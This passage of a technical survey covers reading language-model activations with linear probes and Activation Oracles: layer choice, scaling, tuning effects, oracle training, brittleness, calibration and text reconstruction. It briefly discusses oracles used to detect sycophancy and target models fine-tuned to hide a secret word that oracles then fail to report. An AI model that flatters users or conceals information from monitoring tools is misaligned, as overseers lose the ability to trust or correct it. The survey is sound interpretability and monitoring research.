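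The best layer also varies within a single model and task. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for harmful requests on larger base models and chose the layer eight times, using a different set of training prompts each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice ranged from the 13th to the 24th of 32 layers, or 41 to 75 percent depth. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged from 58 to 96 percent. When probes on many neighbouring layers perform about equally well, small changes in the data determine which layer scores best.

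Small datasets make this worse. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four instruction-tuned models for the kind of task a prompt poses, using 16 categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, but only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Some categories became readable earlier than others, and accuracy in Mistral-7B dropped in the late layers. The exact order in which categories became readable depended heavily on preprocessing. The main analysis, which standardised the activations, gave an order whose rank correlation was only 0.287 with the order from raw activations and 0.101 with the order from activations scaled to equal length, where 1 would mean the same order. Bouwens therefore draws conclusions only about early, middle and late phases.

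The evidence supports searching the layers between about 40 and 80 percent depth, using separate data to choose one, instead of using the last layer by default. It doesn't support naming one best layer for a model.

### Why the ends of the network read worse

A probe can't read a property that depends on several words until attention has combined them, which limits the early layers more for some properties than for others. For the ten emotions studied by Bollepally and colleagues, a probe reached most of its best score from the embeddings alone. On Wu and Wei's true/false pairs, where single words carry almost no information about the label, the first layer was nearly useless.

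Late layers have a different function because the final vector must favour the right next token. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked for this change in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to break an activation into many components, called features, with only a few active at once. The number of features tied to the content of the next token rose quickly from about 1,500 at layer 17, the halfway point, to 3,500 at layer 24, and stayed there. The number tied to a broad category of nouns barely changed from layer 15 until the last layer, where it jumped. So information about the theme of a text may remain in the late layers, alongside a growing amount of information about the next word.

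If specialisation is the cause, training a model directly on a property should make that property easiest to read from the last layers. Odonnat and colleagues tested this with image models. The middle layers did best on images unlike the model's training data, but after further training on those images, accuracy rose steadily to the last layers. This fits a general rule that the last layers suit the task the model was trained on, and that other properties may be easier to read from earlier layers.

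Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern more narrowly to next-item prediction. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle, while four image models trained in other ways improved up to the last layer. But Odonnat and colleagues also found intermediate peaks in image models that don't predict the next patch, at least on harder datasets, so next-item prediction cannot be the whole explanation.

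Skean and colleagues add an account based on compression. Put the activations of a text's tokens at one layer into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which describe how the activations spread over different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction and $\log 10$ if they spread equally over ten. In Pythia models the entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip gets deeper as the models grow from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Skean and colleagues take this to mean that the middle layers have thrown out noise and kept what matters.

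The evidence for that last step is weak. They show that entropy and related measures correlate with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but almost any two quantities that peak or dip halfway up a single model will correlate. Low entropy also doesn't show what the model has discarded, which might be the detail a reader wants. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, question the search for a single best layer. They argue that useful information is spread unevenly over several layers, and they select and combine a few layers for each task.

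### Larger models are easier to read

Wu and Wei also measured how the error falls with model size. For this they mostly used a stronger probe, which reads every layer at every token, and up to a million labels. On the true/false task the error fell from 0.18 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 for the 72-billion-parameter model. A simple curve fits all seven sizes to within 0.012:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

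where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86. The curve gives about 0.14 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.12 at 3 billion, so going from the smallest model to one six times as large removes about a third of the error.

Small models also need more labels before a probe does well. With $D$ labels, the error is roughly

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

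The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance error and the best achievable error that remains to be closed. In separate fits, the 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to close half of that gap, and the 72B model needed 240. When a probe trained on a few hundred examples fails on a small model, the failure may therefore be due more to the number of examples than to the activations.

The choice of probe also matters more in small models. With a million labels, the probe that reads all the activations beat the one that reads a single activation by 0.08 AUROC in the 0.5B model, but by less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. With 10,000 labels or fewer, the single-activation probe usually did as well or better in the small models, because it has far fewer weights to fit.

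How well a model's activations can be read depends on more than its parameter count. Doubling the size cut the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. Longer training also helps at a fixed size. The error for OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released base model. On the benchmark tasks of Odonnat and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B scored higher at the last layer than Qwen3 8B.

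Model size may well matter less for sentiment or gender in ordinary text, because a larger model can add little when the words alone readily predict the label. Wu and Wei built their own pairs because existing safety datasets were too easy. On 14 of those datasets, a classifier given only the words reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of them, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.90 with 32 labels.

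### Base and instruction-tuned versions

The most direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models covers the same seven Qwen2.5 sizes. With 100,000 labels, the tuned model's error on the true/false task was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's at every size. In OLMo-3 7B, tuning helped most when there were few labels. The error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16 with 1,000 labels, and from 0.111 to 0.096 with a million. With a million labels, the first stage of tuning, on example responses, produced the whole gain. However, two tuned Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did slightly worse than the curve for Qwen3.5 base models predicts.

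The probe read a template token just before the reply, and instruction tuning extensively trains a model to gather information for the reply at that token. Part of the gain may therefore come from where the information ends up, and the gain might shrink if the probe read the words of the text instead.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* avoids this problem by giving plain text to both the base and tuned versions of each model. In four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, newly trained probes for harmful requests still scored 0.016 to 0.052 AUROC higher on the tuned version. One would expect a gain here, because developers tune models to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones, but they have no similar reason to sharpen the difference between past and present tense.

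The same study also applied the base model's probe to the tuned model without retraining it. Tuning had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 34 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.006 to +0.027. Geometry explains most of this. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them, which is 87 percent at 30 degrees. An AUROC of 0.93 would then fall only to about 0.90. Any movement at right angles to the probe's direction does not change its score.

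Other properties show similar stability. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes for attributes of entities transfer from base to tuned models. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) found that base and tuned versions had similarly shaped layer curves for moral categories. This is weaker evidence, because even the best model's activations explained only about a quarter of the variation in the human moral ratings.

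Tuning seems to tie late activations more closely to the model's answer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared directions that represent which software tool a model is about to call. At the last layer used for steering, these directions lined up with the output direction of the tool's name 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly in tuned models as in base models. If sentiment behaves the same way, late readings from a tuned model asked for the sentiment are especially likely to reflect the answer it is about to give. None of these comparisons covers sentiment, named entities, tense or gender, so it is still unknown how much tuning changes those readings in small models.

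### Separate probes or one general probe

A researcher who wants to read several properties from the same activation could train a separate probe for each or one probe for all. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, compared the two options in three instruction-tuned models. They trained probes to detect whether a reply obeyed a request, with a specialist probe for each of nine tasks and a general probe for all nine together. The tasks ranged from writing a sentence with a given number of characters to writing a positive or negative review. The table gives some of their mean accuracies and the average of the nine specialists, calculated from their figures.

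| Task | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Gemma 2 2B IT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (next size up) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Includes a given word | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Sentiment | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Topic | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Average of nine specialists | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| General probe | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The general probe scores 4 to 8 points below the average specialist. These numbers are all low because they average over every layer, several kinds of probe, and token positions that include the template before the reply begins. During the reply, the best linear probes mostly reached 0.85 to 0.95. Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret the near-chance readings before the reply as a sign that the models don't plan compliance in advance. That inference is doubtful because they supplied replies collected beforehand from other models and existing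 texts, so a model's activations before the reply could hardly indicate whether the reply would comply.

Probes for character count and other formal requirements passed 0.9 within the first layers, while those for sentiment and topic peaked later. Sentiment and topic were easier to read in the largest model than in the smallest, but character count was not. There was only one model per size, each from a different family, so the differences between models may come from family rather than size.

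The sentiment row measures whether a review has the sentiment that was requested, so a positive review counts as a failure if the request was for a negative one. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot determine whether two separate yes/no facts agree, so it succeeds only if the model has already combined the request with the reply. Reading the sentiment of the review alone should be easier, and accuracy may peak at a different layer.

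Specialist probes rarely worked well on tasks they had not been trained on, though some transferred to related skills. The topic probe for Llama, for example, scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on leaving out a given word. A reader that answers questions about many properties therefore needs either separate weights for each property or a way to change which property it reads based on the question.

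## Asking a second language model about an activation

Unlike a probe, a verbalizer takes an activation and a written question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and writes an answer. The same weights are used for questions about tense, gender or a property that nobody had in mind during training. Anthropic, some of whose researchers helped develop Activation Oracles, describes the hope as having probes "on demand", but small models have only partly fulfilled it so far.

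### From patching to training

The first verbalizers, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), needed no training. Both methods insert an activation from one run of a model into another run with a different prompt. For example, a researcher might store the activation at the full stop of "Maria loved London.", halfway up a 36-layer model. The researcher then runs the same model on a new prompt, such as "Describe this message: ?", and replaces the vector at the question mark with the stored activation at an early layer. Attention can carry information from the inserted activation to later tokens, and the model continues the prompt with a description.

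This can work because every layer takes in and outputs vectors of the same width, but it is fragile because the early layers never received vectors from layer 18 in training. Karvonen and colleagues found that models not trained for this task answered yes/no questions about activations at close to chance, though they suspect this was due more to the prompt format than to a basic inability.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt added training in LatentQA, also in 2024. They used synthetic conversations in which the system prompt gives the assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. A copy of the model receives activations from the conversation and a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", and is trained to give an answer such as "Formal and professional". Nobody has an independent record of what an activation means, so the training answers describe the text that produced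 it, as they do for nearly every verbalizer since.

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the same design but trained on a much broader mixture of tasks. They called the result an Activation Oracle.

### Inside an oracle prompt

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Training keeps the original parameters fixed and adjusts a low-rank adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The same network can therefore produce activations as the target model with the adapter off, then answer questions about them as the oracle once the adapter is switched on.

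To ask about a film review with three activations from layer 18, a researcher would write:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The first three question marks are placeholders, one per activation. The oracle never receives the review itself. It processes the prompt in the normal way through its first two layers, and then software adds an activation at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

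Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars denote length. The formula scales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ without changing the direction of $v_i$.

As a made-up example, if $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (12, -9)$, which has length 15, then shrinking $v$ to length 5 gives $(4, -3)$, and adding that to $h$ gives $(7, 1)$. Replacing $v$ with $(24, -18)$, which is twice as long, would give the same result. This norm matching lets one oracle take activations from layers whose typical lengths differ a lot. It also removes all information about length, so if a model encoded the strength of a sentiment only in the length of its activation, the oracle could not detect it.

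LatentQA replaced the vector at the placeholder instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 20-fold during training with injection after the first layer, and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. Adding the vector instead fixed the problem. Injecting after the first or second layer made no clear difference to training in their 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, but injecting after the second gave better results in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

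In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) strengthened the injection in an oracle for Qwen3-8B by multiplying the added term by a constant. This barely changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79 to 85 percent.

### A million training examples

The training mixture has three parts.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must produce |
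| --- | --- | --- |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the activations |
| Yes/no questions | 336,000 | "Yes" or "No" |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | A written answer, as in LatentQA |

The activations come in equal thirds from 25, 50 and 75 percent depth. Each example uses one layer, which is named in the prompt.

Context prediction needs no labels, so it can supply the most examples. Half of its texts come from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. It also trains the oracle to reconstruct text, so a correct answer to another question may come from the reconstructed wording.

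The yes/no questions come from seven datasets with 48,000 examples each. Four cover sentiment, gender, named entities and tense. Together these four have 192,000 examples, nearly a fifth of the mixture. Questions in the other three are about whether a statement is true, whether a stated relation between two things holds, and whether one sentence follows from another.

For each task, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 paraphrases of the question, so that the oracle would not depend on one wording. Karvonen and colleagues added the wrong labels described earlier to half of the questions in only five of the seven datasets, because the other two already contained false examples. If several wrong labels were possible, they picked one at random.

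For a one-word answer, training minimises

$$-\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{activations}, \text{question}).$$

This is the loss that logistic regression minimises for a probe, apart from the penalty on large weights. The second model uses a whole network instead of a weighted sum, and the property to be read is specified in its input instead of being fixed in the weights.

Two thirds of the yes/no examples use a single activation from a random position one to five tokens before the end of the text. Always using the same position made the oracle brittle on new data. The remaining third use a run of up to 50 activations. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

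Training on a broader mixture seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues tested three successively larger mixtures, plus the untrained model, on twelve combinations of model and test. The full mixture did best in ten of them. More examples alone could explain that, so they also compared two oracles for Qwen3-8B, each trained on 400,000 examples. The first was trained only on the two kinds of question, while 60 percent of the second's examples were context prediction. The second did better on most tests, although far fewer of its examples involved answering questions.

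### Trained tasks and held-out tasks

A high score on a trained task shows that the oracle works as a probe with a text interface. The test sentences are new, but the oracle's training included thousands of similar ones with the same questions. Only held-out tasks can test whether it can answer other kinds of questions.

Karvonen and colleagues used seven held-out tasks. The oracle had to identify which language a text was in, what topic a news item covered, whether a sentence was about one person or several, whether a headline was about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China (three separate tasks), and whether a historical figure was male. Each task had 250 texts and three randomly chosen paraphrases per text. The oracle received one activation from near the end of each text.

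Some of these tasks resemble the training questions more than others do. Asking whether a headline is about Obama is close to asking whether a text mentions London, and the historical figures task repeats the gender question with little more than a name as evidence. No training question resembles the tasks on language and grammatical number.

Qwen3-4B is the small model with the most direct results. Its standard oracle averages about 65 percent on the seven tasks, where guessing gives 50. Oracles that read several layers at once do better:

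| Target model | Layers read at once | Mean accuracy on held-out tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6–72.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 73.7–76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (next size up) | 1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (next size up) | 3 | 75.6–77.5 |

The ranges cover versions that differ in how often training resampled the token positions. The method changes little. With $N$ layers and $K$ token positions, the prompt contains $N \times K$ placeholders grouped by layer, and the injection formula stays the same.

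The gains from reading more layers are too large to be explained by sampling error, since with 250 texts per task the margin of error on the seven-task average is about 2 points. Reading three layers of the 4B model works better than reading one layer of the 8B model. Most of the improvement comes from language identification and grammatical number, where accuracy rises from about 60 percent to between 80 and 90 percent with six layers.

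One explanation is that a model works out such simple features early, so an oracle that reads one middle layer misses them. But Bauer and colleagues also got a gain on Qwen3-8B when the oracle read five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, whose contents must overlap heavily. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the oracle more vectors. Training a single-layer oracle on early layers alone would help separate the two explanations.

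The extra layers barely changed the Qwen3-4B oracle's accuracy on the seven trained tasks, which include all four properties. Accuracy was already high, and it improved only slightly on the named-entity task.

An oracle for a much larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gives a rough comparison of the properties. According to its model card, hosted by FriendliAI, the oracle reads five adjacent layers at 58 to 68 percent depth and was trained on 1.47 million examples.

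| Task | Accuracy of the 35B oracle (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Tense | 96.2 |
| Named entities | 92.3 |
| Gender | 86.7 |
| Sentiment | 85.8 |
| Grammatical number (held out) | 92.4 |
| News topic (held out) | 80.8 |
| Language (held out) | 72.4 |

These scores are weak evidence of how well a 4B model would do. The ranking of the four properties may also reflect the datasets more than the model, because the card gives no text-only baseline for any of them. Language identification has the lowest score, though it would be one of the easiest tasks for a reader who could see the text.

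Since labelled data exist for all four properties, a researcher could train an ordinary probe instead. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on several narrow tasks about a model's reasoning, and the oracles regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A linear probe also needs only 2,560 multiplications to read one Qwen3-4B activation, while an oracle needs roughly 4 billion for every token in its prompt.

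Anthropic also warns that an oracle may be too expressive. A target model might encode several facts about a user without combining them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality could make that inference itself, and its answer would look like the target model's own conclusion. The same concern is an argument for using simple probes, and an oracle can infer much more than a simple probe can.

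### Results by input layer

On the yes/no tasks, Karvonen and colleagues got similar accuracy from activations at 25, 50 and 75 percent depth, and also at 33 and 66 percent, which were not in the training data. Accuracy was much worse at 0 and 10 percent. Activations at those depths may contain less of the relevant information in usable form, but they are also unlike any the oracle was trained on, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

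The choice of depth matters more when the answer isn't in the text. In the secret-word task, a target model is trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it, and the oracle has to name the word. Karvonen and colleagues got better results at 50 percent depth than at 75 percent on this task and two related ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found the opposite in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, where accuracy was 6 percent at 50 percent depth and 41 percent at 75 percent depth. For Gemma-2-9B, 25 percent depth was the best of the three trained depths.

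Bauer and colleagues searched the layers of Qwen3-8B at finer intervals. Layer 22 of 36, at about 62 percent depth, scored highest on their tests, which mostly concern a model's reasoning. It beat layer 18 by only 0.025 on a scale where chance is 0. So a researcher reading sentiment or tense has little to gain from a long search, but one looking for hidden information should test several depths on each new model.

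### A verbalizer for several models

An Activation Oracle reads activations only from the model it was copied from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) removes this restriction with a trainable adapter, a small network that turns one activation from the target model into a sequence of vectors resembling word embeddings. A second language model, the decoder, receives these vectors followed by the question.

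Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder's parameters stay fixed, and the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct the text up to the activation. The second stage trains the adapter and some extra decoder weights on about 950,000 questions and answers. All texts are at most 64 tokens long. Another language model wrote the answers and was instructed not to repeat the dataset's label. For a negative film review, the answer might describe what the critic disliked without using the word "negative".

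The 1,500 test questions ask about the sentiment, emotion, topic or gist of a text, or about facts in short encyclopedia entries. None come from datasets for named entities, tense or gender. The table gives results for activations from Qwen3-4B, measured by BERTScore, which is how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Scores near or below zero mean the two have little in common.

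| Method | Classification-style | Facts | Gist | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.315 | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.344 |
| LatentQA | 0.308 | 0.349 | 0.309 | 0.327 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.234 |
| Patchscopes | −0.047 | −0.340 | −0.077 | −0.190 |
| SelfIE | −0.064 | −0.343 | −0.087 | −0.199 |

Both untrained methods fail throughout, so training makes the big difference. The trained methods have nearly the same classification-style scores, and the new design's lead over the Activation Oracle comes mostly from facts. This comparison gives no reason to prefer one trained verbalizer to another for reading sentiment.

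A control experiment gives further reason to doubt the classification-style scores. Without the activation, the fine-tuned decoder still did far better on these questions than the original decoder, because it had learned what answers to such questions usually sound like. Removing the activation lowered performance much more on facts and gist. Any verbalizer's sentiment score should therefore be compared with the score the same verbalizer gets without activations.

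The decoder's size also affects the result. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score was 0.323 for a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.369 for one with 4 billion and 0.388 for one with 14 billion. The activations were identical each time, so a small decoder's low score can reflect the decoder's own limitations. Qwen3-4B decoded the Llama activations almost as well as Llama itself, which scored 0.379.

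### Answers that change with the wording

Small changes in the input can flip an oracle's answer. In one language-identification example with the Qwen3 oracles, removing the punctuation at the end of the text changed the answer to "Yes" for both the single-layer and multi-layer versions. Position may explain part of this, because the oracle reads an activation near the end of the text and deleting the full stop changes which token that is. In another case, which position can't explain, adding "Hi" before the question "Does this model provide harmful information?" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

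An oracle with 76 percent accuracy may change its answer about the same activation when someone rephrases the question. Accuracy averaged over three paraphrases doesn't show these changes, so a single answer is weaker evidence than the average suggests.

Oracles can also be biased towards one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. They tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. Suppose the score for "Yes" is always below the score for "No", by 1 point when the right answer is yes and by 3 when it is no. The oracle then answers "No" every time and is right half the time, although the gap between the scores separates the two cases perfectly. Answering "Yes" whenever the gap is below 2 points would make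 every answer correct.

The 65 percent for Qwen3-4B is an accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold, so it may understate what that oracle can distinguish. Using AUROC, or choosing the threshold on separate labelled data, avoids this problem.

Bias towards "No" may not explain every failure. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) also tested for sycophancy and reported an AUROC of at most 0.60, though they used the larger Qwen3-32B and only 20 prompts. If they calculated the AUROC from the scores and not from the final yes/no answers, a bias towards one answer would not have affected it.

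When the question is open, the answers are more often vague. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle 77 questions about the model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and physics, and 49.4 percent of the answers were generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" could apply to almost any calculation. Some of the more specific answers were wrong. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond.

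More specific answers aren't necessarily more accurate. According to its model card, the 35B oracle gives vague answers only 8.6 percent of the time, but on a test for invented details, 75.4 percent of its answers are plausible but wrong. Yes/no questions about sentiment or tense rule out vague answers, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the oracle read it from the activation or guessed.

### Confidence

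An oracle would be more useful if it could indicate which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to get a confidence value from four oracles, for models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, all on the secret-word task. They chose this task because each question has one exact answer that never appears in the text. They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

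$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. It is zero if answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and so on for every bin. AUROC here measures how well the confidence value separates correct answers from wrong ones. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four models.

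| Source of the confidence value | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 41.4 | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41.4 | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| Probability of the answer word | 41.4 | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40.2 | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Scores for all 20 candidate words | 64.6 | 0.078 | 0.940 |

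The written confidence score is nearly useless. In the Gemma-2-9B oracle, it was 100 for almost every answer. Agreement among repeated answers is a much better measure of confidence, and it can also be used to filter answers. Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of those were correct, compared with 46.6 percent without the filter.

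Scoring a list of candidates improves an oracle's answers because it excludes generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the right word in free text. For sentiment, gender and tense, the possible answers are always known in advance, so there is no reason to let the oracle write freely. For tense, comparing the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future" should work better than reading the first word it produces. No one has measured the improvement for these properties, or in models under 8 billion parameters.

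### Concepts that an oracle fails to report

An oracle may also fail to report something the activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to produce target models that each hide one of five words. They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each target model. One would expect an oracle trained on the "moon" model to be especially good at finding "moon".

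Instead, an ordinary oracle did best on target models that were trained only on the word game and gave hints, naming the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word from the target named it 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word as the target only 35 percent. Counting close associations as correct raised the three figures to 99, 86 and 51 percent. The differences were smaller for target models that refused to give hints, because every oracle did worse on them.

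Linear probes could still detect the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, and further tests traced the failure to changes that training had made in the oracle's middle and late layers. A plausible reason is that the hidden word affected every training activation, whatever the question, but almost never belonged in the answer, so ignoring it would have lowered the training loss.

The same could happen with sentiment, named entities, tense or gender if the training data are narrow enough. For example, an oracle trained only on favourable reviews, with questions about everything except sentiment, might learn to ignore sentiment. Training a probe on the same activations takes little compute and can check for this. If the probe finds the property and the oracle doesn't, the oracle is failing to report information that the activations contain.

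## Whether the answer comes from the model's state or from the reconstructed text

Suppose an Activation Oracle receives activations from the review "contains no wit, only labored gags" and labels the review negative. It may have decoded the target model's own classification, or it may have recovered enough of the words to classify the review itself. The second route is text reconstruction, which most papers call text inversion. It would produce the same answer even if the target model had misclassified the review as positive.

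The objection applies less to a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum and so can't reconstruct a sentence and then interpret it. A verbalizer can do both, and much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words around an activation. A verbalizer can also answer using information it learned in training, regardless of what the activation contains.

### Six tasks that need no activations

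Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested the objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, both the next size up from the small models in this report, and six sets of text fragments from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. One fragment is "supported. The iPhone 4s can also run iOS", and the question is which company developed the product. An answer counts as correct if the right name appears in its first 20 tokens.

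Li and colleagues compared three methods. The trained verbalizer used the LatentQA method and received the activations of all tokens from one layer. Patchscopes received only the last token's activation. They inserted it into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them, which gave Patchscopes 32 attempts per question on Llama. The text-only baseline was the unmodified model with the fragment and the question in its prompt. The table shows accuracy for Llama, with the verbalizer scores averaged over activations from the first 15 layers.

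| Task | Texts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
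| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For Ministral, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. A reader with no access to activations therefore does at least as well as the trained verbalizer. The fragments often don't contain the answer, but the baseline can supply facts such as who makes the iPhone from its own training, and so can a verbalizer that started as a copy of the same model.

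On Llama, the trained verbalizer and the baseline both average 0.64, but the verbalizer did significantly better on both athlete tasks, which contain two thirds of the texts. Weighted by the number of texts, its average would be 0.71, against 0.66 for the baseline. This lead may arise because the verbalizer was trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the name. The Patchscopes average is unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one item at a time instead of in parallel.

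### Rebuilding the sentence

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough information to recover the text. They used 8.8 million passages to train inverters, which are models that reconstruct the input text from activations at layer 15 of 32. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale up to 100. The inverter scored 95 when it received the activations of all tokens. With only a single activation, an inverter based on Llama scored 6, and one based on T5-Base, an older and much smaller model, scored 13.

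The reconstructions preserve more than their low scores suggest. One fragment gave May 2, 2003 as an American release date. T5-Base kept the country and the year but moved the date to September 23, while Llama kept only the country and put the release in September 2004. In a fragment about a team that had moved into Pizza Hut Park, T5-Base changed the venue to the Emirates Stadium and Llama changed it to the Toyota Center. A third fragment described a woman whose brothers were Percy and Eric Snow. T5-Base gave her two brothers called Swan, and Llama changed her into a man with brothers called Boolas. Both models kept past events in the past and replaced one sports venue with another, but they got most of the names wrong. Three examples are too few to rank the properties, but they suggest that text reconstructed from one activation may be accurate enough to answer a question about tense, but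 would often give the wrong answer about a specific name.

Next, an unmodified Llama answered the six sets of questions from the reconstructed text alone. It averaged 0.64 with text recovered from all activations, the same as with the original text, and 0.31 with text that T5-Base recovered from one activation. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with many attempts, but only 0.10 when limited to the same source layer and a single attempt.

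So reconstructing the text could account for most of these verbalizers' performance. The experiment doesn't show that they work this way, because a verbalizer that read "Apple" directly from the activation would get the same score.

### Facts that the prompt does not contain

To separate the two routes, Li and colleagues put the answers into the target model's weights and kept them out of the prompt. For PersonaQA they invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave it a prompt with only a name, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and asked the verbalizer, which had not learned these facts, about the six attributes.

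In the first version of the dataset, the attributes fit the name's stereotype, so Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so Aziz is French and skis. The fantasy version uses only invented words. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six attributes, with Llama as the target model.

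| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The target model had learned the fantasy facts, since it got 50 to 92 percent of them right when asked directly, depending on the attribute. The 0.12 for Patchscopes comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers. An ordinary Llama with the same number of attempts and no access to the activations did almost as well on those two.

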